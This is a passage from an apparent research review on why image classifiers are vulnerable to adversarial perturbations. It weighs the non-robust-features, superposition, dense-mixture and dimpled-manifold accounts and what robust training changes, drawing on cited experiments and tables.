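Step 4 of the argument is that predictive patterns look like noise to people. The training experiments make it likely that inversions of standard classifiers contain class information, but it could take several forms. The search might add patterns that mean nothing to people, such as a trace left by a type of camera. It might add pieces of familiar things, such as the grain of a crab's shell, but too faintly for anyone to notice. Or it might add a little of thousands of features unrelated to crabs, because the network stores them too close to its crab features. All three could look like static, but only the first would consist of patterns unfamiliar to people.

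### Fine detail and coarse detail

If classifiers use patterns that people overlook, fine detail is the obvious place to look for them. The Distill comment on high-frequency detail describes networks trained and tested on ImageNet photographs that had been passed through an extreme high-pass filter, which leaves only the finest detail. The filtered photographs look plain gray to a person, but the networks picked the right class out of 1,000 half the time.

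The photographs look gray because so little contrast remains, and rescaling the pixel values makes the detail visible. Sharp outlines and hair also consist largely of high frequencies. So these networks were probably relying in part on the ordinary structure of objects, at a contrast too low for people to see.

The same comment reports tests in which a wave of a single frequency was added to every test image. A standard classifier withstood low-frequency waves but not medium- or high-frequency ones. Adversarial training improved robustness to medium and high frequencies but reduced it for low ones. In simulated fog, a low-frequency change, it reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. Adversarial training thus seems to replace one set of sensitivities with another.

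*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) applies this kind of analysis to inversions. Each inversion started from a random CIFAR-10 photograph, and the paper compares which frequencies changed. The changes were mostly in the low frequencies for a robust classifier and mostly in the middle frequencies for a standard one, so even inverting the standard classifier did not simply add the finest possible grain.

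Evidence also counts against equating adversarial perturbations with high frequencies. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) call this a common misconception and find that the perturbations' frequencies depend on the dataset, differing greatly between CIFAR-10 and datasets derived from ImageNet. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that perturbations of CIFAR-10 images still did damage after a filter removed either their high or their low frequencies. On Tiny ImageNet, the damage came mainly from low frequencies.

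Image size may explain part of the difference. The finest wave a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image can show has 16 cycles across the picture, so a wave with 12 cycles counts as fine detail. In a 224-pixel-wide photograph, the limit is 112 cycles, and the same wave counts as coarse. So the same piece of a crab could be high-frequency in one dataset and low-frequency in another.

Ordinary networks do respond to fine patterns, though. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes networks that received only the high frequencies of each image. Perturbations made for an ordinary network reduced these networks' accuracy to about 10% on CIFAR-10, 20% on the digit dataset SVHN and 50% on a small version of ImageNet. The ordinary network must have been sensitive to some of the same fine detail.

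This doesn't settle whether the patterns are unfamiliar, because frequency describes only the scale of a pattern. Static and photographs both contain waves of every frequency, but a photograph is recognizable because of how its waves line up.

### Pieces of ordinary features

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, by Jacob Springer, Melanie Mitchell and Garrett Kenyon, distinguishes three types of feature. Type A features are robust and respond to things people recognize, such as a whole dog. Type B features are non-robust and respond to small parts of those things, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Type C features are also non-robust and respond to dataset artifacts that are independent of anything robust in the image. Springer and colleagues propose that standard classifiers learn many Type B features and that adversarial perturbations exploit them.

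To test this, they trained networks on relabeled datasets, from which a network learns mainly fragile patterns, and tested them on inversions of robust classifiers, which should contain only robust patterns. If the fragile patterns were separate artifacts, these networks should do no better than guessing on the inversions. The table gives the percentage of correct labels on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. ε is the limit used in training the inverted classifier.

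| Network tested | Real photographs | Inversions of a standard classifier | Robust, ε = 1/16 | Robust, ε = 1/2 | Robust, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1 | 58.3 | 79.9 | 69.2 | 56.3 |
| Robust (ε = 1/2) | 86.5 | 9.9 | 18.2 | 86.5 | 70.0 |
| Trained on the random version | 46.8 | 38.8 | 23.3 | 23.4 | 21.4 |
| Trained on the fixed version | 21.9 | 31.8 | 11.1 | 14.3 | 13.2 |

The network trained on the fixed version matters most, because visible features push it toward wrong answers. It still scored between 11.1% and 14.3% on inversions of robust classifiers. With 10,000 test images, these scores are too high to be luck, and Springer and colleagues treat them as a lower bound on what the fragments contribute. But the effect is small, and the search on a robust classifier may have added fragile patterns too. In that case, the experiment shows only that fragile and robust patterns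 occur together in these images, not that one is part of the other.

On the nine-class version of ImageNet, the same kind of network scored 22% to 25%, but the large share of dog photographs again makes the result hard to interpret. A robust classifier scored 44.1% on inversions of a standard one, even though it should do no better on them than on randomly labeled photographs. The CIFAR-10 results are more trustworthy.

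In the column for inversions of a standard classifier, a robust classifier identified the target's class no better than chance, while another standard network identified it correctly 58.3% of the time. The invisible change therefore contained class information that standard networks share and that the robust one did not use. Feather and colleagues found much less agreement between networks, but their inversions started from noise, which may have reduced the agreement.

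Springer and colleagues also found that standard networks did best on inversions of a very slightly robust classifier (ε = 1/32). Similarly, perturbations of length up to 2 aimed at a particular class seldom transferred from a standard ResNet-50 but transferred far more often from one trained at about ε = 1/16.

Fragments of familiar patterns would explain well why slight adversarial training improves transfer between networks. Any of several small parts may be enough to identify a dog, so one network might learn the nose and another the ear. A pattern could then be specific to one network and still come from the dog. A slightly robust network has to use larger pieces, which are more likely to include the parts that other networks learned. But slight adversarial training might instead improve transfer by removing accidental quirks, whatever the remaining patterns consist of.

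Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, looked for non-robust features inside the network. They added random noise to the last convolutional layer and adjusted its strength for each channel to keep the prediction correct and the noise close to the channel's natural variation. They classed channels that tolerated a lot of noise as robust and the rest as non-robust.

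Kim and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10. When the attacks succeeded, the non-robust channels alone gave the attacker's label about 93% of the time. Maximizing these channels' activations produced pictures that people could recognize, often as the wrong class. Kim and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are meaningful to people.

Three aspects of the method weaken this evidence. The main experiments used adversarially trained networks, the pictures relied on image priors, and the procedure for separating the channels used the correct label. The robust channels alone were 99.87% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 79.73% for the whole network, which is possible only because the label was used to choose them. Once the procedure has set aside the channels that support the correct class, the others will tend to support whichever class the attack promoted.

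### Small mixtures left by training

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, give a mathematical account of how ordinary features could acquire a fragile part. They model an image as

x = Σ z_j · M_j + noise

where the M_j are basic features at right angles to one another, and only a few of the strengths z_j differ from zero in any image. The label depends on a weighted sum of the strengths. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that standard training of a network with one hidden layer produces many neurons whose weights look roughly like

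w ≈ M_j + (k/d) · Σ s_i · M_i

Here d is the number of features, k is roughly the number in an image, and s_i is the weight of feature i in the label. The sum runs over all features other than j, so each neuron learns one real feature plus a tiny amount of every other, which they call a dense mixture.

Suppose d is 10,000, k is 100, and every s_i and every constant the theory leaves open is 1. An image contains 100 features with a strength of 0.1 each, so its length is 1. A neuron's own feature, when present, raises its response by 0.1. The mixture contains 0.01 of each other feature. Because the strengths in an image are as often negative as positive, these features' contributions largely cancel, and the mixture typically contributes only about 0.01 to the response.

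Adding 0.001 of every feature to the image changes it by a vector of length 0.1, a tenth of the image's own length. The mixture's contributions no longer cancel, but add up to 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.1. The neuron responds as strongly as if its own feature had appeared, although no single feature has changed enough to notice.

The mixture builds up because each step of gradient descent moves the weights in a direction that agrees with the label on average, and the sum of all features, each weighted by its effect on the label, is one such direction. The mixture has almost no effect on natural images, so standard training does not remove it. More data would not remove it either, since the proof holds for unlimited training data. Perturbations transfer between networks because the direction does not depend on the starting weights.

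Ilyas and colleagues hold that a classifier learns fragile patterns because they make it more accurate. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, by contrast, the mixture adds almost nothing to accuracy, and a robust network could do equally well. Yet a perturbation along the mixture contains a little of every feature that favors the target class, so it could carry class information and still look like static. It resembles one of Goh's contaminated features, except that the contamination comes from useful features. Allen-Zhu and Li conjecture that adding such mixtures to training images would have an effect similar to that of the relabeled datasets.

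Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on AlexNet and ResNet-34 fit their theory. Adversarial training changed most neurons' weights only modestly, with a typical similarity of at least 0.8 between the weights before and after, but it raised ResNet-34's accuracy under attack from zero to more than 42%. Pictures of its deeper features changed from a car with clutter to a cleaner car. However, adversarial training started from the standard network's weights, which would keep the two networks similar even if the theory were wrong. Allen-Zhu and Li also acknowledge that the mixtures in real networks may have more structure than those in the theory.

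### Interference between crowded features

Superposition could make a network fragile even without dense mixtures. A layer with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles, but for thousands that are nearly so. If most features are absent from most images, a network can store one feature along each of these directions and tolerate the overlap. Reading off feature j then gives

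reading = a_j + Σ a_i · (v_i · v_j)

where a_i is the strength of feature i, v_i is its direction in the layer, and the sum over the other features is the interference.

Suppose the direction for "crab" overlaps by 0.1, positively or negatively, with the directions of 2,400 other features. This is about how much directions overlap when they are spread evenly through 96 dimensions. A photograph that contains ten of the other features at full strength typically changes the crab reading by about 0.3, because the positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. The network can learn to ignore readings this low.

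An adversary can choose the signs so that nothing cancels. The best attack adds the crab feature at a strength of 0.04 and each of the others at 0.004, with the sign of its overlap. The crab reading rises by

0.04 + 2,400 × 0.004 × 0.1 = 1

which is what a real crab would produce. If the features are independent patterns in the image, this change has a length of only 0.2, whereas adding a crab directly would take a change of length 1. In general, the saving is about the square root of the number of features per dimension, which here is √25 = 5.

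A sum of 2,400 unrelated features, each at less than half a percent of its full strength, would probably look like static. Only 4% of the effect comes from the crab feature. The rest comes from features stored nearby, such as those for wheels or windows, so the static would consist of familiar things, most of them unrelated to crabs.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in a toy model that Nelson Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2022. The network compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to restore them:

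h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

When features are rarer, the network stores more of them in the same 20 dimensions. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on features of varying rarity and attacked each with changes a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack, but dipped where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and the robust networks were often even less vulnerable than that number would suggest. The arrangement of the features evidently matters as well as their number.

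Gorton and Lewis then studied ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with various attack limits. Nobody can count a real network's features directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate a layer's activations by combining a few entries from a large learned dictionary. With the same number of entries per image, the approximations were more accurate for robust networks than for standard ones. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition in the robust networks and say they have no other hypothesis.

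Another possible explanation is that a robust network may keep less information about the image, which would make its activations easier to describe regardless of how densely it packs that information. The non-robust features hypothesis also predicts fewer features after robust training, so the result does not favor superposition over this hypothesis.

They also counted active dictionary entries. In the last stage of ResNet-18, unaltered images activated 126 on average and images perturbed by PGD activated 351. The increase is consistent with attacks working through many features at once, but images perturbed by a weaker, single-step attack activated only 128. A dictionary learned from ordinary photographs might also need many entries to describe any unusual activation, whatever caused it.

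In their account, perturbations look like noise because they alter many features that are unrelated except for being in superposition with the attack's real targets. They explain the relabeling result by saying that perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful circuits. This explanation is brief, and the fixed version of the dataset makes it hard to work out in detail. Traces of wheels and windows would help a new network recognize real crabs only if it arranged its features much as the attacked network did.

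### How far superposition explains real classifiers

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give a reason to expect similar arrangements. In a simple linear network, the most efficient change for moving an input from class s to class t is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where W maps the input into a narrow layer and w_t and w_s are the directions along which the network reads off the two classes. Perturbations found by gradient search matched this formula closely, with similarities between 0.92 and 0.97.

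They then varied which features tended to occur together in the data. With independent features, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of perturbations transferred. With paired features, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the features in a ring, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. So the data can determine how features interfere, and a new network could learn the same interference from the same kind of data.

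Stevinson and colleagues also inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the overlaps between class directions with how each attack affected classes other than the original and the target. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Width of the layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and actual effects | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
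|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Overlap between classes explains the form of the attacks well when the layer is very narrow. But widening the layer removed four-fifths of the overlap and hardly changed the accuracy under attack. Of the images classified correctly before the attack, the share still classified correctly under it fell from 20% to about 15%. Stevinson and colleagues take the flat accuracy as evidence that the fragility is not a side effect of reduced capacity. It is also evidence that overlap in this layer was not the main cause.

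They conclude that superposition is sufficient for fragility, not that it is necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that a formula for the best attack does not by itself show that superposition is the cause.

The inversions described at the start raise a similar difficulty. The ResNet-50 for Restricted ImageNet has 2,048 dimensions in its penultimate layer and only nine classes, so the class directions do not have to overlap. Superposition could still cause the noise, but it would have to involve smaller features or earlier layers, where it is much harder to measure. Gorton and Lewis admit that they have no way to change superposition in a real network, so they cannot test whether reducing it would make the network robust or say how much of the fragility it causes.

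Critics on the Alignment Forum also argue that the correlation in the toy model fits the non-robust features hypothesis too, because a network that represents more features gives an adversary more features to exploit. They add that the measure of features per dimension can mislead, because in some networks doubling a layer's weights quadruples the measure without changing any answer. This second objection does not apply to the toy model, which uses the same weights to store and restore the features and so cannot rescale them freely.

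Another objection is that in 2022 Huang and colleagues found shallow, wide networks to be more fragile than deep, narrow ones of the same size and accuracy. If crowding causes fragility, the deep, narrow networks should be more fragile. Defenders of superposition reply that a narrow layer need not be more crowded, since a deep network can spread its features over more layers. The finding counts against a simple version of the theory but does not refute it.

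*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, by Adam Elimadi, tries to combine superposition with the non-robust features hypothesis. Elimadi used the same toy model but made 30 of the 100 features strong and the other 70 weak, and called the weak ones non-robust. At all four levels of rarity tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70. The standard network kept all 100 at two of the levels. On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves fewer features to store.

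The design makes this result almost inevitable. The weak features had a maximum value of 0.2, while at the highest rarity tested the adversary could change an input by about 0.9, so no network could have restored the weak features reliably. The toy model also has no class labels, so it cannot show that the dropped features predicted anything.

### Measurements that could decide

All of these accounts are consistent with the static being a sum of many faint parts. They differ on what each part would look like if isolated and amplified, and on whether it is related to the target class.

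A dictionary from a sparse autoencoder could help answer both questions. For an inversion that moves a beagle toward "crab", researchers could list the entries that the search activated, measure how much each contributed to the match, and look at the photographs that normally activate it most strongly. If the static consists of fragments, most of the match should come from entries for shells, claws and legs. If it comes from superposition, most should come from entries unrelated to crabs, as in the example where they supplied 96%. Entries that are common in crab photographs but match nothing a person can identify would be evidence of unfamiliar patterns. Gorton and Lewis counted the entries that attacks activate, but did not report what they were.

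Dense mixtures and superposition would be harder to tell apart this way, because both involve very many features. Widening the layers should distinguish them. Extra dimensions reduce the overlap between features, but they would not stop gradient descent from forming mixtures, which appear in Allen-Zhu and Li's model even when the features do not overlap. The experiment would have to widen every layer, not just the last one.

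A simpler test, which needs no dictionary, would use a network trained on the fixed version of the relabeled dataset, because such a network relies mainly on invisible patterns. Researchers could show it real photographs with the animal or vehicle cut out, and others with only the background removed. If the patterns are pieces of the object, accuracy should drop sharply without the object and stay fairly high without the background. If accuracy stayed high without the object, the network would have to be using something in the background, and researchers could then check whether that was ordinary scenery or an invisible artifact.

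## What robust training changes

According to step 5, robust training makes inversions recognizable by removing predictive but fragile patterns from the representation. The contrast between standard and robust inversions is the most striking visual evidence for the hypothesis. But robust training could produce the same contrast by removing sensitivity to changes that never occur in photographs and so predict nothing.

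### What the adversarial loss penalizes

Suppose a two-class classifier responds to three patterns. A visible shape favors the correct class with strength 5, a faint texture favors it with strength 0.4, and a third pattern has strength 0 because it never varies in photographs. An adversary can shift any one of the patterns by 3 toward the wrong class.

| Pattern | Strength in photographs | Strength under attack |
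|---|---|---|
| Visible shape | 5 | 2 |
| Faint texture | 0.4 | −2.6 |
| Pattern that never varies | 0 | −3 |

Standard training rewards weight on the shape and the texture. Weight on the third pattern doesn't affect the classifier's output on photographs, so the network's random initial weight on it tends to remain. Adversarial training penalizes weight on both the texture and the third pattern. The resulting classifier has lost both a predictive pattern and a useless sensitivity, and its inversions don't show which of these changes made them recognizable.

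The first visual evidence came from gradients, which look noisy for standard classifiers and follow edges for robust ones. Tsipras and colleagues describe robust training as building invariances into a model, which covers both kinds of loss. A noisy gradient is weak evidence about how a standard classifier labels photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, as *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recounts. Loss and accuracy depend only on the outputs for the photographs themselves, not on how the outputs change for nearby images. Adversarial training constrains the gradients because it uses them to find perturbed images.

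### Changes that lead away from photographs

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, develop the main alternative to the view that robust training removes non-robust features. They treat natural images as lying on a thin sheet, or manifold. An on-manifold change moves a photograph along the sheet to another natural-looking image, and an off-manifold change moves it off the sheet at a right angle to the surface.

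For a class score f, a photograph x and random noise u with off-manifold part u_off, they call the model off-manifold robust to degree ρ if

average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))² ≤ ρ

A small ρ means that little of the model's response to noise comes from the off-manifold part. They prove that for very small noise this is equivalent to

‖g − g_on‖² / ‖g‖² ≤ ρ

where g is the gradient of f and g_on is its on-manifold part. The proof is short because a small change u alters the score by about g · u. The two averages are then proportional to the squared lengths of the off-manifold gradient and the whole gradient. The theorem therefore restates the property in terms of gradients but does not explain why robust models have it.

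For that, Srinivas and colleagues consider training with a penalty on the gradient's squared length, which splits into two parts:

loss on photographs + λ · ‖g_on‖² + λ · ‖g_off‖²

Even a gradient penalty that treats all directions alike should remove off-manifold sensitivity first. Reducing the off-manifold gradient does not raise the loss, since no photographs lie in that direction, but reducing the on-manifold gradient eventually does, because the classifier needs some of it to tell photographs of different classes apart.

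In a linear classifier, each training step adds a weighted sum of training images to the weights. If all the images lie in a 20-dimensional subspace of a 1,024-pixel space, the part of the random starting weights outside that subspace never changes. With starting weights of about 0.03 per pixel, that part has a length of 0.95. If the part within the subspace ends up with a length of 0.5, 78% of an inversion's squared length is static left over from the starting weights. This static predicts nothing and doesn't come from overfitting. A penalty on the size of the weights gradually removes it without changing the classifier's answer for any photograph.

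Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods, each at many strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then restores them, and measured how much on- and off-manifold noise of a fixed size changed the output. With little or no robustness training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As they strengthened this training, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant.

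With very strong training, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked less natural again. The researchers had compared them with gradients from a diffusion model, which estimates how to make a noisy image more like a photograph, and the similarity peaked at an intermediate training strength. They call the three stages weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness. The second is named after the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best classifier possible for the data. Excessively robust networks on small ImageNet pictures showed the same decline in accuracy and similarity. Removing more sensitivity is therefore not always better, since an inversion can reveal little about a classifier that ignores even natural changes.

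Accuracy fell steeply only in the last stage, which suggests that much of the sensitivity lost earlier was of little use. But a network might also have dropped a predictive texture and relied more on a visible shape that predicts the same class, in which case accuracy would have stayed stable despite the loss.

The estimate of the manifold is a bigger problem. Suppose every crab photograph contained a faint texture of length 0.2 and every dog photograph contained its negative. The texture would predict the class perfectly, but leaving it out would add only 0.04 to an autoencoder's total squared error for an image. The autoencoder would probably drop it, and the experiment would count a predictive pattern as off-manifold.

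The reference gradients probably favor visible features as well. For CIFAR-10, they were computed on images with added noise of standard deviation 0.5. If two classes differ by a distance of 0.5 along a faint texture, a classifier using only that texture would identify the correct class just 69% of the time under this noise.

In theory, the two accounts can agree. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier lie on the "signal manifold", which contains only the parts of an image that carry information about the class. Faint textures belong to the signal if they carry such information. The researchers also hypothesize that gradients look meaningful exactly when they lie on this manifold. This hypothesis assumes that class information is visible.

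One test of this idea used handwritten digits with an irrelevant letter "A" added to each image. The standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made the difference much larger. The letter had nothing to do with the label, so the sensitivity that the robust network lost here was useless.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites the off-manifold account as a reason to use robust classifiers when editing images to show what would change a prediction.

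### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, by Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel, describes how off-manifold sensitivity could arise. In this model, training first moves the classifier's boundary close to the manifold of natural images, then bends it into shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The second step is easier if the classifier's score changes steeply at right angles to the manifold, because the dimples can then be shallow. In a test with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly during the first passes through the data and then fluctuated.

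On this view, a perturbation toward "guacamole" looks like noise because it moves the image away from all photographs, including those of guacamole. Adversarial training only deepens the dimples in the decision boundary, which makes the off-manifold route to the boundary longer and leaves the on-manifold route about the same. The shortest route to the boundary therefore includes more natural-looking change.

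A simple version has two directions, and the score changes at a constant rate along each. The boundary is 5 units away along a visible on-manifold direction. The table gives the shortest change that reaches the boundary as the dimple deepens.

| Off-manifold distance to the boundary | Length of the shortest change | Visible part of that change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 1.32 |
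| 10 | 4.47 | 4.00 |

The visible part grows by a factor of 200, even though the classifier uses the visible direction exactly as before. A classifier can therefore produce recognizable inversions without learning new visible features or losing predictive ones.

Shamir and colleagues tested their account by splitting perturbations into on- and off-manifold parts, again with an autoencoder. The on-manifold parts were visually meaningful. For example, one began to open the loops of an 8 to make a 2, and another painted the grass below a plane blue to make it look like a ship at sea. The off-manifold parts looked like noise but caused nearly all of the change in the classifier's answer.

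This evidence is weaker than it appears. The estimated manifold has ten to a hundred times fewer dimensions than the image space, so even a random perturbation would have 90% to 99% of its squared length off the manifold. An autoencoder trained on natural images also tends to allow only natural-looking changes, so the on-manifold part of a perturbation could look meaningful even if the classifier contributed little to its appearance.

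Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that leaving the manifold can't fully explain adversarial examples, because earlier work by Stutz and colleagues found some on the manifold. Shamir and colleagues cite the same work and note its claim that on-manifold examples are ordinary generalization errors. The dispute is partly over which errors need a special explanation.

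The dimpled manifold account also leaves open why perturbations transfer between networks, as its authors acknowledge, and it has trouble explaining the random version of the relabeled dataset. They describe the two theories as complementary, with off-manifold directions corresponding to non-robust features, but disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about what adversarial training changes. In the feature account, the network learns to use different features, whereas in the dimpled account it learns a similar boundary with deeper dimples.

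### Recognizable pictures without adversarial training

Other training methods can help to show whether adversarial training itself matters. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used randomized smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of an image:

F(x) = average of f(x + u), where u is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

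Unlike adversarial training, smoothing comes with a guarantee. The answer cannot change within a distance of

(σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, the guaranteed distance is about 0.73.

Kaur and colleagues used an existing ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise but no adversarial training. They altered images over 300 steps to raise the score of a chosen class, averaging gradients over 20 noisy copies and limiting the total change to a length of 40. The noise-trained network produced images that resembled the chosen class, while a standard network did not. Adding adversarial training to the noise training made no large visible difference. They made all of these comparisons by eye.

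So recognizable pictures don't require adversarial training. But smoothing could remove both kinds of sensitivity, as adversarial training does. If a faint texture has a strength of 0.4, it indicates the correct class only 79% of the time under noise with σ = 0.5, while a shape with a strength of 5 remains almost perfectly reliable. Training with this noise would therefore tend to make the network rely less on the texture, even though the texture predicts the class in clean photographs.

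Averaging may also improve the picture without changing the network's weights. Srinivas and colleagues note that gradients averaged over noisy copies of an image tend to look sharper than the ordinary gradients of standard models. Running the smoothed search on a network trained without noise would separate the effect of the averaging from that of the training. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) proves that training with Gaussian noise includes an objective that aligns the model's gradients with those of the data, which is a theoretical reason to expect some effect from the training.

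Feather and colleagues found that training models with random perturbations did not make their inversions more recognizable to people. The amount of noise may explain the difference. A random perturbation of length 3 in a 224-by-224 color image moves the image only about 0.008 along any one direction, far too little to disturb a texture with a strength of 0.4. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a total length of about 194 and moves the image about 0.5 along every direction.

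A network can also become robust without training on any altered images. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, on ordinary ImageNet photographs with a penalty on the gradient of the loss:

L(x, y) + λ · Σ |∂L/∂x_i|

If an adversary can change each pixel value by a small ε, the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient with respect to the pixels. Adding a penalty on this sum therefore approximates the adversarial loss near each photograph. In a separate experiment, the gradients of the class scores were trained to follow the edges in the photograph, with no penalty on their length. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 4 steps on the 256-step scale.

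| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Correlation of gradient size with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | −0.45 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | +0.56 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 56.12% | +0.56 |
| Alignment with edges | 76.80% | 35.02% | +0.61 |

The gradient penalty gave about 92% of the robustness of adversarial training. Earlier attempts had done much worse, probably because they used networks whose gradients change in jumps. With a ResNet-50, the penalty gave 6.82% accuracy under attack with the usual ReLU activation function and 30.00% with a smooth one.

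Standard networks were most sensitive in flat areas such as clear sky, and robust networks were most sensitive at edges. Both accounts predict this. Sensitivity in flat areas may be useless because photographs vary little there. But in the two-Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, sensitivity is useful where images of the same class vary least, and the best classifier is most sensitive there. All three alternatives to standard training lowered ordinary accuracy by between 6 and 8 percentage points, which suggests that the networks lost something useful along with any useless sensitivity.

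The edge experiment is evidence that meaningful gradients can themselves cause robustness, as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue. Their training did not limit the length of the gradients, though the length may have fallen anyway.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, had already trained gradients to point toward the class they were supposed to represent. For every class t, the loss included the term

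1 − cosine of the angle between the gradient of class t's score and a target direction

One kind of target pointed from the training image toward a single example of the class, and another pointed toward the average image of the class. A third was the difference between a diffusion model's gradient for that class and its gradient for images in general. The networks trained only on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The table shows their accuracy, with attacks limited to a length of 0.5.

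| Training | ResNet-18, unaltered | ResNet-18, attacked | Vision transformer, unaltered | Vision transformer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 80.51% | 0.87% |
| Toward one example | 79.46% | 46.63% | 78.06% | 15.47% |
| Toward the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 78.98% | 13.73% |
| Diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 85.75% | 61.02% |
| Adversarial | 86.79% | 60.82% | 72.81% | 42.99% |

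With ResNet-18, aligned gradients came with a drop of at least 12 points in ordinary accuracy, so the networks may well have lost predictive patterns. The most interesting exception is the vision transformer trained with the diffusion model, which became much more robust while its ordinary accuracy rose by about 5 points. This is the best evidence here that a network can become much less fragile without a net loss of useful information.

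The transformer could have lost some predictive textures and still gained more from learning better visible features, so this result doesn't show that it lost only useless sensitivity. Ganz and colleagues think the alignment acted as a beneficial regularizer, because transformers are very flexible and CIFAR-10 is small. The diffusion model also gave the transformer class information that standard training did not.

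### Larger structures and image-text models

Robust networks seem to use larger structures, which would make their inversions easier to recognize regardless of what else the networks had lost. With stronger smoothing (σ = 1), Kaur and colleagues' searches tended to produce a single coherent object, while weaker smoothing (σ = 0.25) gave features scattered across the image. This suggests that recognizability depends partly on the size of the patterns a network uses. But strong noise also obscures fine detail most easily, and that detail may or may not predict the class.

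*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* cites earlier findings that robust models rely more on shape and standard ones more on texture. It also tests whether robust models' similarity judgments are closer to people's. The NIGHTS benchmark measures how often a model agrees with people about which of two images is more like a third. Adversarial fine-tuning raised agreement from 87.2% to as much as 92.3% for a CLIP model with a convolutional image network, and from 85.1% to as much as 91.9% for one with a vision transformer. DINO, a transformer trained without labels, improved only from 90.2% to 90.9%.

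The same fine-tuning reduced the CLIP models' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs. Losing only useless sensitivity should not reduce accuracy, so the drop is consistent with the models losing patterns that predict the class but don't affect how people judge similarity. But fine-tuning can also damage useful features by accident, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

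Searching for an image that matched a written description mostly produced noise with standard CLIP models and recognizable subjects with robust ones. With the robust model, inversions of the same photograph from different starting noise differed mainly by small shifts or a left-right flip. The model had evidently kept the photograph's content and discarded some details of its position.

The effect of robust training extends to text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) inverted the text encoders of CLIP models and recovered more of the original words from robust encoders than from standard ones. Captions contain no pixels, so an explanation that also covers this result would have to be broader than one about faint pixel patterns.

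Salvatore and colleagues studied everything that a classifier confidently assigns to a class, not just images near photographs. Starting from random noise, they raised a class probability until it passed 90%, and collected many such images. They then measured how many dimensions the collection filled, using

(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

where the λ_j are the variances along its principal directions. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the result was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. The most robust of their 18 networks had about 250.

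Recognizable images appeared only for the classes with the lowest values in the most robust networks. One network with 43% accuracy under attack still produced only noise-like images, so moderate robustness was not enough in this kind of search.

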